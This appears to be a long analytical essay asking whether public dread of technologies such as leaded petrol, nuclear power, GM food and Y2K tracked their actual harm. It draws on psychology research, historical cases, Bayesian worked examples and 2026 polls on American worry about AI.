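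The same reasoning limits how far a credence can be expected to climb. If it is now *p*, the chance that it will ever reach *k* times *p* is at most 1/*k*. For instance, a woman puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent, but thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she will one day put it at 2 per cent. If she trusts her future judgement, a catastrophe must follow in at least 2 per cent of the cases in which she gets that far. Those cases alone contribute 1.2 per cent (0.6 × 2%), which is already more than the 1 per cent she started with. The most she can consistently allow is a 50 per cent chance of doubling. In general, if *q* is the chance of reaching *k* times *p*:

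*q* × *kp* ≤ *p*, so *q* ≤ 1/*k*

The limit is very strict for people who think the risk is tiny. Carlsmith mentions the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put it at about one in five million. Anyone with that credence should be at least 99.99 per cent sure that they will never see evidence that takes them to one in 500. (Thorstad has since said that his figure was too generous, and that he is not convinced it makes sense to estimate the risk at all.)

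Carlsmith found the same problem in his own work. In 2021 he estimated a 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65 per cent chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then, which implies only about an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe if the systems exist (5 ÷ 65). He realised he would be much more worried than that if he actually faced such machines, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

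### Whether the calm or the fear is the mistake

The limit can show that a person's earlier and later beliefs are inconsistent, but not which is wrong. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying, who knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane. They should not raise their estimate now, because they have good reason to distrust the later one. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more, because it will have seen more evidence. If his future self were less afraid, he would take that as evidence too.

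He had also once treated his own lack of fear as a reason for doubt. "Your gut can be smarter than your head," he writes, and he still thinks that people who don't feel what they claim to believe should stop and wonder why. He now gives his gut less weight on AI because he has felt surprised by things he had already predicted. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an intuition support him, since nobody has had practice with unprecedented events, but they count equally against trusting a feeling of alarm.

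People's calm about AI is easier to assess when they give a reason for it. David Barber, the director of University College London's Centre for Artificial Intelligence, told the New Statesman that he had heard the arguments about runaway intelligence but had no "visceral sense" of them, because people don't give these systems the agency they would need to carry out such threats. Others can check whether that was true of AI in 2023 and whether it still is. Hinton's explanation, that the outcome is too awful, is a reason to avoid thinking about the danger but not to doubt it. He also said that he was not confident in any of his conclusions, so some of his calm may have been ordinary doubt.

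The limit also applies to credences, not feelings. A soldier can reasonably be more frightened in battle than he was at home, even if he judged the danger correctly from the start. A sudden rise in dread after a new AI system is released therefore need not mean that people have changed their minds about the risk or were wrong before.

Stronger feeling does not always bring better judgement either. A student who replied to Carlsmith in *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level* had begun to feel the risk as well as believe in it. The student examined the arguments more closely as a result, but also became depressed, lost motivation and thought less clearly. This is one person's experience, and the student mentions other difficulties and a history of obsessive rumination. Carlsmith answered that how to live with such feelings is a separate question from whether they are accurate.

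### What people can make but cannot imagine

Günther Anders, a German philosopher, had described a similar gap, which he thought affected everyone. In the first volume of *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), he argued that people can now make things whose effects they cannot imagine, and that their feelings fall even further behind. His main example was the nuclear bomb. He wrote that we can fear our own death, but sharing the mortal fear of even ten people is too much for us, and the thought of the end of the world leaves us with almost no feeling. By analogy with "subliminal", he called the bomb's effects "supraliminal", meaning too large for people to notice.

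He wanted people to stretch their imaginations deliberately and find the courage to be afraid. Jonas also thought that people have to work to feel an appropriate fear. If they are right, asking the public how they feel about a new technology is a poor way to discover its worst dangers, because people are least able to feel those.

Yet people did fear nuclear weapons. Nuclear fallout scored near the top of the dread factor on Slovic's map of 81 hazards. Anders could answer that the end of humanity deserves far more dread than this, but he would then have to say how much would be enough, and nobody has a way to measure that. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, suggest that nuclear war was easier to fear because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. On this account, people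 can feel an enormous danger if they have seen a smaller example of it. AI has not yet produced such an example, which would explain why Carlsmith pictured almost nothing.

### Learning from experience and from descriptions

Global warming alarmed climate scientists long before it alarmed most of the public. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Elke Weber (2006) argued that this was partly because the two groups learned about it in different ways. She treats fear and worry as an early-warning system that makes people act, and thinks they respond much more strongly to experience than to statistics.

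One of her experiments shows how much the way people learn about a risk can affect their choices. People chose between two decks of cards. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other, nine cards out of ten paid $10 and the rest paid nothing, so both decks averaged $9 a card. Only 24 per cent chose the safe deck when they learned about the decks by turning over as many cards as they liked, compared with 72 per cent when they saw charts of the odds.

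Weber explains that people who learn from experience give the most weight to recent results. A rare bad card has usually not appeared recently, and in a short trial it may not have appeared at all. When it does appear, they give it too much weight. Their worry is therefore too low most of the time and too high just after a disaster. Players of the Iowa card game similarly overlooked the rare, large losses in deck B.

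In 2006 few people in rich countries had noticed any serious harm from global warming, though some climate scientists had seen its effects in the Arctic. Warming also seemed familiar and avoidable, because people thought they could move somewhere cooler. Weber expected the public to become worried once the damage was obvious, but warned that by then it might be too late.

Weber's theory does not clearly predict whether people will be too calm about AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day without harm is learning from experience, and should become calmer. But people know about an AI catastrophe only from descriptions, and Weber notes that they usually give too much weight to small probabilities they read about. Sometimes they ignore such probabilities altogether, as when homeowners on a flood plain don't buy subsidised insurance.

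Weber also reports that people can become less worried about a danger that has not diminished. In an exercise with Argentine farmers, a forecast of bad weather made them more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although the political situation had not changed. She suggests that people have a limited capacity for worry. They also tend to take one precaution and then stop, perhaps because the first relieves their worry. A war, a recession or a single weak law could therefore reduce dread of AI without making AI safer.

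### One child and millions

In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, Slovic (2007) studied a related failure of feeling, which he called psychic numbing. He asked why people who would go to great lengths to rescue one person often become indifferent when that person is one of many. He argued that death tolls fail to arouse emotion, so people cannot rely on moral feeling alone to stop genocide and also need moral argument and effective laws.

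The best-known evidence comes from an experiment on charity. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave each person a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters pictured and described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing severe hunger. Others gave statistics, such as that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children. Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. The average donations were as follows.

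| | Letter about Rokia | Letter with statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| After the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people more consistent only by reducing what they gave to Rokia. In a later experiment with 159 people, adding statistics about millions of other hungry children to a letter about Rokia reduced the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. People who saw only the statistics gave an average of $1.14.

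Small and colleagues think that Rokia aroused sympathy and that careful thought weakened its influence. However, people who read about her in the first experiment did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. Donations were more closely correlated with feelings among people who read about Rokia without the lesson (0.55) than in the other three groups (0.33 to 0.39), but this supports the explanation only indirectly.

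The donation result now looks doubtful. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) found no advantage for appeals about one person. FORRT's database of repeated experiments lists one attempt to replicate *Sympathy and callousness*, by Maier and colleagues, who found no effect. Other researchers repeated Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov's similar experiment with 1,835 Americans and found no evidence that people would give more to save one sick child than to save eight. However, *Compassion Fade* (2014) reported four studies in which people felt most for a single child and less once there were two.

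Still, the failed replication is consistent with Anders's argument, which requires only that feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. It doesn't require people to care more about one victim than about many. People offered about the same amount to save one child as to save eight, even though the medicine in the story cost $500,000 either way. The experiment is a crude measure of concern, because people were imagining how they would spend $5.

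The implications for dread are less clear. Donors feel sympathy for strangers, but someone who thinks about human extinction is also thinking about their own death and their family's. They could be numb to the deaths of billions and still be very frightened for their children.

### Experts and the public

Hinton and Carlsmith had both accepted a detailed argument, so their beliefs could get ahead of their feelings. Many members of the public have never heard the argument or don't believe it, so their calm doesn't necessarily mean that their feelings lag behind their understanding. Experts also work with AI every day, and Weber notes that familiarity with a technology tends to make it seem less risky. The schoolteacher may therefore have become afraid early and Hinton late.

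Some experts have responded differently from Hinton. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, told the BBC in 2023 that he felt "lost" over his life's work and found the situation emotionally challenging.

Trippenbach and colleagues looked for resistance among the public. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

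Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why feeling lags behind understanding: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and they find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. But the paper takes these reasons from earlier psychology and does not test them. The research on reminders of death is also disputed. In the Many Labs 4 project, about twenty laboratories tried to repeat a classic experiment in which thinking about death made people defend their worldview, and did not find the effect.

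There are simpler explanations for the low score. People may have found the messages about extinction unconvincing, or may have seen nothing they could do to prevent it. The test also measured only which messages people preferred, so a message could come last and still frighten them. Trippenbach and his co-authors work for campaigning and policy organisations that want to mobilise the public, and their results are more useful for choosing campaign messages than for measuring fear.

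They also acknowledge that around 60 per cent of people in several polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. The public does not seem to be refusing to think about the danger, though people can tell a pollster they are concerned without feeling much. To find out whether the public shares Hinton's gap between belief and emotion, researchers would have to ask the same people how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much they fear it.

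## Public alarm and actual harm in earlier technologies

Many older technologies have been in use long enough for researchers to compare public dread of them with the harm they did. The four views of dread imply different results for this comparison.

| View | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| People feel a danger before they can explain it | Dread came before specialists' warnings, and more often with harmful technologies than with harmless ones |
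| Dread misleads | Dread followed vivid stories and news coverage, and was about as common with harmless technologies |
| Dread measures something experts leave out | People dreaded imposed, unfamiliar or uncontrollable technologies, whatever the death toll |
| Feeling lags behind understanding | Specialists warned first, and the public stayed calm until it could see the damage |

These predictions overlap. If people dreaded a technology that killed nobody, their dread may have misled them, or they may have objected to something other than deaths. The views differ most clearly on whether people sense a danger before specialists do or stay calm until long after specialists have described it. It therefore matters who became alarmed first, what they feared, what specialists thought at the time, and what happened.

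### Leaded petrol

In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that a little tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, stopped petrol engines from knocking. Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous. According to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy*, public health experts questioned the company's decision when it began selling leaded petrol, and one called the concentrated additive a "malicious and creeping" poison.

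The wider public became alarmed in October 1924, when workers making the additive at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey went violently insane. Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* lists seven deaths at Bayway, ten at a DuPont plant and at least two in Dayton, Ohio, though other accounts put the Bayway deaths at five. Newspapers called the product "loony gas", and New York City banned it. Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* describes how a company doctor told reporters very little. This backfired the same day, when the Yale scientist Yandell Henderson identified the substance and called it "one of the most dangerous things in the country today".

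Workers at the refinery were uneasy before the press was. They already called the building where the men made the additive the "loony gas building" and joked about undertakers with those who worked there. This is probably the best example in this story of people sensing a danger before anyone explained it to them. But unlike motorists, the workers had seen colleagues behave strangely, so they had the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought sound intuition requires.

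The manufacturer of the lead petrol additive suspended sales in 1925 while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General examined 252 drivers and garage workers in Ohio. In January 1926 the committee reported that it found no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that small amounts of lead might cause less obvious illness over many years, and asked for more research. Companies with a stake in the additive then paid for most of that research, and within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead.

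The harm from leaded fuel was slow and hard to see. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their baby teeth did worse on intelligence tests. Between 1976 and 1980, as refineries added less lead to fuel, the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to leaded exhaust had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. That figure depends on applying the results of smaller studies to the whole population, but few scientists now doubt that the harm was large.

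The public dreaded leaded petrol before it had done most of its harm. However, people mainly feared sudden madness, which was a greater risk for workers who handled the concentrate than for anyone who breathed exhaust. They also stopped worrying after 1926, just as exposure began to grow. Whether leaded petrol counts as a danger the public foresaw therefore depends on whether public feeling is measured in 1925 or in 1955.

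Some specialists were much closer to the truth. Henderson predicted in 1925 that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. Many public health experts later thought the controversy began in the 1970s, but Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* traces it to the 1920s. The official verdict of 1926 was about short-term effects, but it also reassured people about gradual poisoning, which the committee had barely been able to study.

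### Nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power took some of their most frightening numbers from the government. The US Atomic Energy Commission's 1957 report, WASH-740, estimated that a severe reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the report became the favourite reading of antinuclear critics. The Commission began an update in 1964, and the new estimates were even worse because reactors had grown. Public dread of reactors in the 1970s partly reflected these specialist calculations, so it was not an independent warning.

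The Commission hoped to put these numbers in context by showing that accidents were rare. One contractor, working from very limited data, could say only that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors, that could mean up to two major accidents a year. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, engineers then borrowed fault-tree analysis from NASA and aircraft manufacturers. They worked out which chains of equipment failures could melt a reactor's core, and combined the probabilities of the failures in each chain. The resulting Reactor Safety Study, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per year of reactor operation.

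This can be compared with the record of the world's reactors since then. In *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, published by the campaign group WISE International, the physicist M.V. Ramana counts severe accidents at five commercial reactors: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. CleanTechnica's *Nuclear Power Is Not Safe* (2019) cites an industry figure of about 17,000 reactor-years of operation by February 2019.

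core melts expected at the study's rate: 17,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.85

observed rate, counting reactors: 17,000 ÷ 5 = one in 3,400 reactor-years

observed rate, counting accidents: 17,000 ÷ 3 = one in about 5,700 reactor-years

Before Fukushima, the Institution of Mechanical Engineers had calculated a rate of one in about 4,600, but its count included a 1957 fire at Windscale, a British military reactor. Depending on the count, core melts have been roughly three to six times as frequent as the study estimated.

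The study was therefore probably too optimistic, but three accidents are too few to be sure. If the true rate were one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of at least three separate accidents in 17,000. The study also covered American designs, and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet one.

Engineers were slow to admit how uncertain the estimate was. A review committee had complained that the study greatly understated its margin of error. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, used operating experience to argue that the core-melt estimate could not be too low. About half of the core at Three Mile Island had melted two years before the paper appeared, but engineers found this out only in the mid-1980s, when they could look inside.

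The public made a larger mistake in the opposite direction by overestimating how many people nuclear accidents kill. Hannah Ritchie of the research site Our World in Data has compared energy sources by deaths per terawatt-hour, which is about as much electricity as 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. She attributes several hundred deaths to Chernobyl and about 2,300 to Fukushima, where nearly all the deaths resulted from the evacuation rather than from radiation.

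nuclear: about 2,700 deaths ÷ about 97,000 terawatt-hours = 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour

coal: 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, nearly all from air pollution

On these figures coal has been about 800 times as deadly as nuclear power. The ratio depends heavily on how many people will eventually die of cancer because of Chernobyl, which researchers dispute. A 2006 report for a Green member of the European Parliament predicted up to 60,000 such deaths. Using 60,000 would raise the nuclear figure to 0.64, and coal would still be 38 times as deadly.

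Lay people in the 1970s feared a nuclear disaster rather than a steady toll, and over a quarter of those surveyed gave answers that implied at least 100,000 deaths. Even the highest serious estimates for Chernobyl are well below that. But 17,000 reactor-years of operation are too few to rule out a much worse accident that happens once in 100,000 reactor-years, so the record does not fully settle whether their fear was justified.

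It is also unclear how much effect the dread had. American utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors by late 1975, according to Hansen and Tickner in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Construction had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast. This was more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, though critics often blame public fear for the halt in reactor building after the accident. Fear had a clearer effect in Germany, which began to close its reactors after Fukushima. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the coal and gas plants that replaced them caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution.

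### Genetically modified food

Britons at first bought genetically modified food willingly. A clearly labelled tomato paste sold well in two supermarket chains from 1996. Then, in August 1998, the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on television that genetically modified potatoes had stunted the growth of rats. The Royal Society judged his experiment flawed, but newspapers wrote of "Frankenstein food" and supermarkets soon withdrew genetically modified products. The European Union stopped approving new modified crops and did not resume until 2004.

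British shoppers had a reason to distrust official reassurances about genetically modified food. Ministers had insisted for years during an epidemic of mad cow disease that beef was safe, then admitted in 1996 that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating it. That disease has killed 178 people in Britain. Shoppers could learn from the scandal how far to trust officials, but not whether a genetically modified tomato would harm them.

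Scientists and the public have disagreed about genetically modified food more than about almost any other technology. In surveys by the Pew Research Center in 2014, 88 per cent of members of a large American scientific society thought it was safe to eat, compared with 37 per cent of American adults.

The evidence since then has favoured the scientists. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed about 900 studies and found no good evidence that the modified crops on sale were worse for health than ordinary ones. It also compared the United States and Canada, where people had eaten these foods since the mid-1990s, with western Europe, where people had eaten very little of them. Trends in cancer, obesity, coeliac disease and food allergies were similar in both regions. This comparison would reveal a large effect but could miss a small one. The committee did find a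 serious problem on farms, where weeds had evolved resistance to the herbicide that farmers spray on many modified crops.

Dread of eating genetically modified foods looks like a false alarm, and the people who feel it most strongly do not seem to have noticed something scientists overlooked. Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2019 that the most extreme opponents of these foods scored lowest on tests of scientific knowledge but rated their own understanding highest.

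Many opponents of genetic modification may not be estimating harm. In an American survey by Sydney Scott and colleagues, 71 per cent of opponents said that it should be prohibited however large its benefits and however small its risks. This fits the view that dread reflects something experts leave out, such as a belief that people should not interfere with nature. But dread of this kind can't track danger, because it would stay the same whatever scientists discovered. It can also do harm. In 2002 Zambia's government refused genetically modified maize as food aid during a severe food shortage, and its president called the grain poison.

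### Who raised the alarm first

Specialists knew about the danger of asbestos for generations before it frightened the public. A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers, and in 1930 government investigators found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the 363 workers they examined. Builders went on putting asbestos into homes and schools for decades. It was a familiar material that prevented fires, and its victims died one at a time, often 30 years after breathing it in. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* puts the deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, in the hundreds of thousands.

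Climate scientists also worried long before the public did, which Weber attributed to the public's lack of direct experience. Public concern has both risen and fallen. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who worried at least a fair amount about global warming fell from 66 per cent in 2008 to 51 per cent in 2011. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air rose throughout those years, so the public's worry did not track the danger.

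The public responded much faster to the threat to the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the layer. American shoppers began to avoid aerosols within a year or so, a decade before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. This is an exception to the idea that people stay calm until they see damage. It probably helped that people already feared skin cancer and could easily buy a roll-on deodorant instead.

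Scientists alarmed the public about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, but the danger they warned of has not appeared. Leading biologists called in 1974 for a pause in certain experiments, and about 140 people met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on precautions. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held heated hearings only after this, and temporarily stopped some of the work at Harvard. No epidemic from such an experiment is known, and bacteria altered in this way now make most of the world's insulin.

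The fear of mobile phones is unusual because a layman made it famous. In 1993 David Reynard told a television audience that his wife's phone had caused her fatal brain tumour. Reason's *Science* (1993) complained that anyone who blamed technology could now get on national television, whereas earlier scares had spread through obscure journals. Hansen and Tickner still considered the evidence on long-term use uncertain, but a writer in *Skeptic* maintains that reputable studies show no causal link with any illness. A 2024 review of 63 studies for the World Health Organization found no increase in brain cancer, even among people who had used the phones for more than ten years.

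Specialists gave the first clear warning about leaded petrol, asbestos, the ozone layer, the climate and recombinant DNA, and arguably about reactors too. None of these cases shows the general public fearing a real danger before specialists could describe it. This counts against the idea that people sense such dangers in advance, though less than it might seem, because scientists publish their warnings while ordinary unease is rarely recorded, and pollsters rarely asked about a technology until it was already controversial.

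Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a larger comparison by the sociologist Allan Mazur, who looked back at 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971 and judged 18 valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from officials or campaigners. Neither the amount of news coverage nor hype by journalists or their sources was related to whether a warning was true. If coverage is a fair guide to how alarmed people were, the strength of public alarm did not indicate which warnings were valid.

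Mazur's rule has exceptions. For example, Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* warned Americans about the pesticide DDT in 1962, was a writer, not a research scientist. Mazur's 31 cases all involved a public warning, so we can't tell from them how often people stayed calm about something dangerous.

### When somebody removes the danger

Many early computers stored years as two digits to save memory, so a program might read the year 2000 as 1900. Programmers had noticed this decades before the engineer Peter de Jager published a widely read warning in the magazine *Computerworld* in 1993. By 1999 some people were storing food and water in case the power failed. Governments and companies spent an estimated several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. edie reports that researchers for the European Environment Agency later listed the millennium bug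 as a possible false alarm to investigate.

New Year's Day 2000 may have been quiet because the danger from the Y2K bug was small all along, or because it was large and programmers removed it. The bug itself was certainly real. In 1997 a Michigan grocer found that his tills crashed when customers used cards that expired in 2000. A Sheffield hospital's program, which nobody had properly repaired, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

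Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia prepared much less for the year 2000 computer bug and did not suffer much more. The comparison is useful but limited, because those countries depended less on old computers and used software that foreign suppliers had already corrected. The most reasonable conclusion is that the repairs prevented many expensive failures, but that the collapse some people feared was never likely.

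Scientists can judge some averted dangers more directly. After governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the gases that destroy ozone, researchers measured chlorine levels in the atmosphere as they stopped rising and began to fall. In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world without that agreement, in which two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. Anyone who looked only at the damage so far might conclude that people in 1975 were too afraid of aerosol sprays.

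The historical record can make public dread look less reliable than it was. When dread leads people to take precautions that work, a danger they correctly feared looks like a false alarm.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency made the best-known attempt to count false alarms. Its first report on early warnings, in 2001, described only cases where governments acted too late. The editors had invited industry to suggest examples of needless precaution but found none suitable. For the second report, in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that someone had called overregulation.

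They accepted a case as a false alarm only if authorities had taken measures against a suspected risk and scientists later had "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the activity did not pose that risk. They sorted the cases as follows.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
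| People raised an alarm but no authority acted | 11 | Fluoridated water |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Public fear played a large part in only one of the review's four false alarms, the use of radiation to kill germs in food. In 1976, after a soldier in New Jersey died of a new strain of swine flu, President Ford's experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme because of a possible link to a rare nerve disease, and the epidemic never came. The American government also required warning labels on saccharin because it caused cancer in rats, and in 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize against a crop disease that did little damage that year.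 The review therefore mainly tests the judgement of governments and their advisers.

Unfounded public dread counts here as a false alarm even if no government acted on it. Many British parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine after a 1998 study suggested a link with autism. Hansen and Tickner agree that the evidence is against such a link, but they leave the vaccine out of their four false alarms because no authority restricted it. The 11 unregulated alarms can't all be added to those four, since they include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

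The Scientific Alliance, a British group sceptical of precaution, objected on the Cambridge Network website that the definition excluded any campaign that had not yet led to regulation. It also called the verdict on genetically modified crops a "knee-jerk reaction". The Alliance wrongly said that the review treated the evidence on the vaccine as uncertain. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the analysis in more detail. He argued that it labelled risks as real when nobody had demonstrated harm, for instance by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as facts.

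Some of the verdicts support Cox. The list of real risks includes the contamination of Sydney's water in 1998, although surveys found no rise in illness among the city's three million consumers. Mazur counted the American scare of 1959 over weedkiller on cranberries as mistaken, while Hansen and Tickner call the evidence uncertain and admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently. If all 32 uncertain cases and all 11 unregulated alarms were groundless, false alarms would rise from 4 to 47, or from 5 per cent of the list to 53 per cent. The true figure is presumably in between, but the range is too wide to be very useful.

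A more basic problem is that most of the cases on the list came from a few critics of regulation. One such source was the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. Hansen and Tickner show convincingly that such critics often call an alarm false too soon. But it does not follow, as they conclude, that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers. The Agency chose its missed dangers because they were instructive and took its false alarms from other people's complaints, so neither collection can be used to estimate how often either mistake happens.

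### From a record to a probability

Suppose a historian did have a fair sample. In this invented example, people dreaded eight of ten harmful technologies before the harm came, and they also dreaded five of ten harmless ones. A new technology appears, and the historian estimates a 20 per cent chance that it will do serious harm before asking how people feel about it. She then learns that people dread it.

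Out of 100 such technologies, 20 would be harmful, and people would dread 16 of those. They would also dread 40 of the 80 harmless ones.

chance of harm, given dread: 16 ÷ (16 + 40) = 29 per cent

chance of harm, given no dread: 4 ÷ (4 + 40) = 9 per cent

People dreaded 80 per cent of the harmful technologies but also half of the harmless ones, so their dread raises the probability that a technology is harmful by only nine percentage points. Other false alarm rates would give very different results.

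| Harmful technologies that people dreaded | Harmless technologies that people dreaded | Chance that a dreaded technology is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 50 per cent |
| 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 29 per cent |
| 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 20 per cent |

A rise from 20 to 29 per cent could still justify action. The economist Talbot Page argued in 1978, in a passage cited by the National Academies, that such decisions must take into account how bad each mistake would be as well as how likely it is. If a precaution is cheap and the possible harm is enormous, 20 per cent is already enough to justify taking it.

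Twenty cases would also be too few to show that dread is connected with harm. If people had dreaded 13 of the 20 technologies at random, at least eight of those 13 would still have been harmful about one time in six.

Averted dangers distort the record further, because a technology made safe in time looks harmless afterward. If dread had led people to fix four of the eight harmful technologies they feared before the damage occurred, the historian would count only six harmful technologies, four of them dreaded (67 per cent), and 14 apparently harmless ones, nine of them dreaded (64 per cent). Dread would look almost worthless as a warning, even though it had prevented four disasters. Learning that people dreaded a technology would raise her estimate of the chance that it was harmful only from 20 per cent to 21.

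Nobody knows the two rates, because people mostly remember technologies that killed many people, such as asbestos, or frightened many, such as the millennium bug. Hardly anyone writes about harmless things that caused no alarm, such as zips and ballpoint pens. If the historian added 90 of those to her list, the share of harmless technologies that people had dreaded would fall from 50 per cent to 5. With the same starting estimate of 20 per cent, dread would then raise the estimated chance of harm to 80 per cent. She would have learned nothing new about dread, because the change depends on whether zips belong on the same list as nuclear reactors, which is a matter of judgement.

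In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) used a more careful method to compare how strictly Europe and America regulate risks. They thought earlier researchers had gone wrong by picking prominent cases, so they gathered nearly 12,000 entries from 403 published lists of risks, reduced them to 2,878 distinct risks and drew 100 at random. Building the list took about a year, and sorting the risks and scoring the sample took another. They found no significant overall difference in strictness from 1970 to 2004, although people arguing from famous examples had confidently concluded that Europe was stricter or that America was.

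Nobody seems to have done the same for dread and harm, and the list that Hammitt and colleagues made would not quite suit this. They admit that it was not a random sample of all risks. Most of it came from academic research on what people worry about, so a technology that never worried anyone had little chance of appearing. A better list might start from old patents or trade catalogues. Researchers would then need to find out how people had felt about each invention before its effects were clear. For anything older than the first opinion polls of the 1930s, newspapers would be almost the only evidence.

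## What public dread of AI is about and what moves it

Researchers have much better evidence of how people feel about AI than of how they felt about leaded petrol. Pollsters asked Americans about AI as early as 1987, and ran at least five national polls on it in September and October 2026 alone. Most of these polls measure concern, worry or expected harm, which is not quite the same as dread.

### How worried people are

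The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. In June 2026, 52 per cent of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Another 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent felt both equally (Pew Research Center, 2026).

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent American surveys that recruited people at random. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones, although the size of the majority depended on whether people could choose a middle answer. Roser left out polls of volunteers because they can be very inaccurate. In one volunteer poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew put the same question to a random sample and got 3 per cent.

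In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of Americans said AI is developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. In a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post the same month, 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

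Americans seem more worried about AI than most people. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) note in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed. People in those countries use much the same AI systems, and a system that escaped human control would endanger them as much as Americans. So the gap probably comes from something other than the danger itself, such as how much people trust their governments or what they expect to happen to their jobs.

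### When the worry rose

Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* reports a March 2026 poll in which Quinnipiac University repeated questions from a year earlier. The results suggest a different trend from Pew's.

| What people said | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
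| AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives (Quinnipiac) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years (Pew) | 64% (2024), 71% (2026) |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56% (2025), 70% (March 2026) |

In Pew's polls, nearly all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, around the time people first heard of ChatGPT, and the overall level has hardly changed since. Among people over 30, concern rose mainly in the first two years. It has kept rising among younger adults, and in 2026 a majority (55 per cent) were more concerned than excited for the first time.

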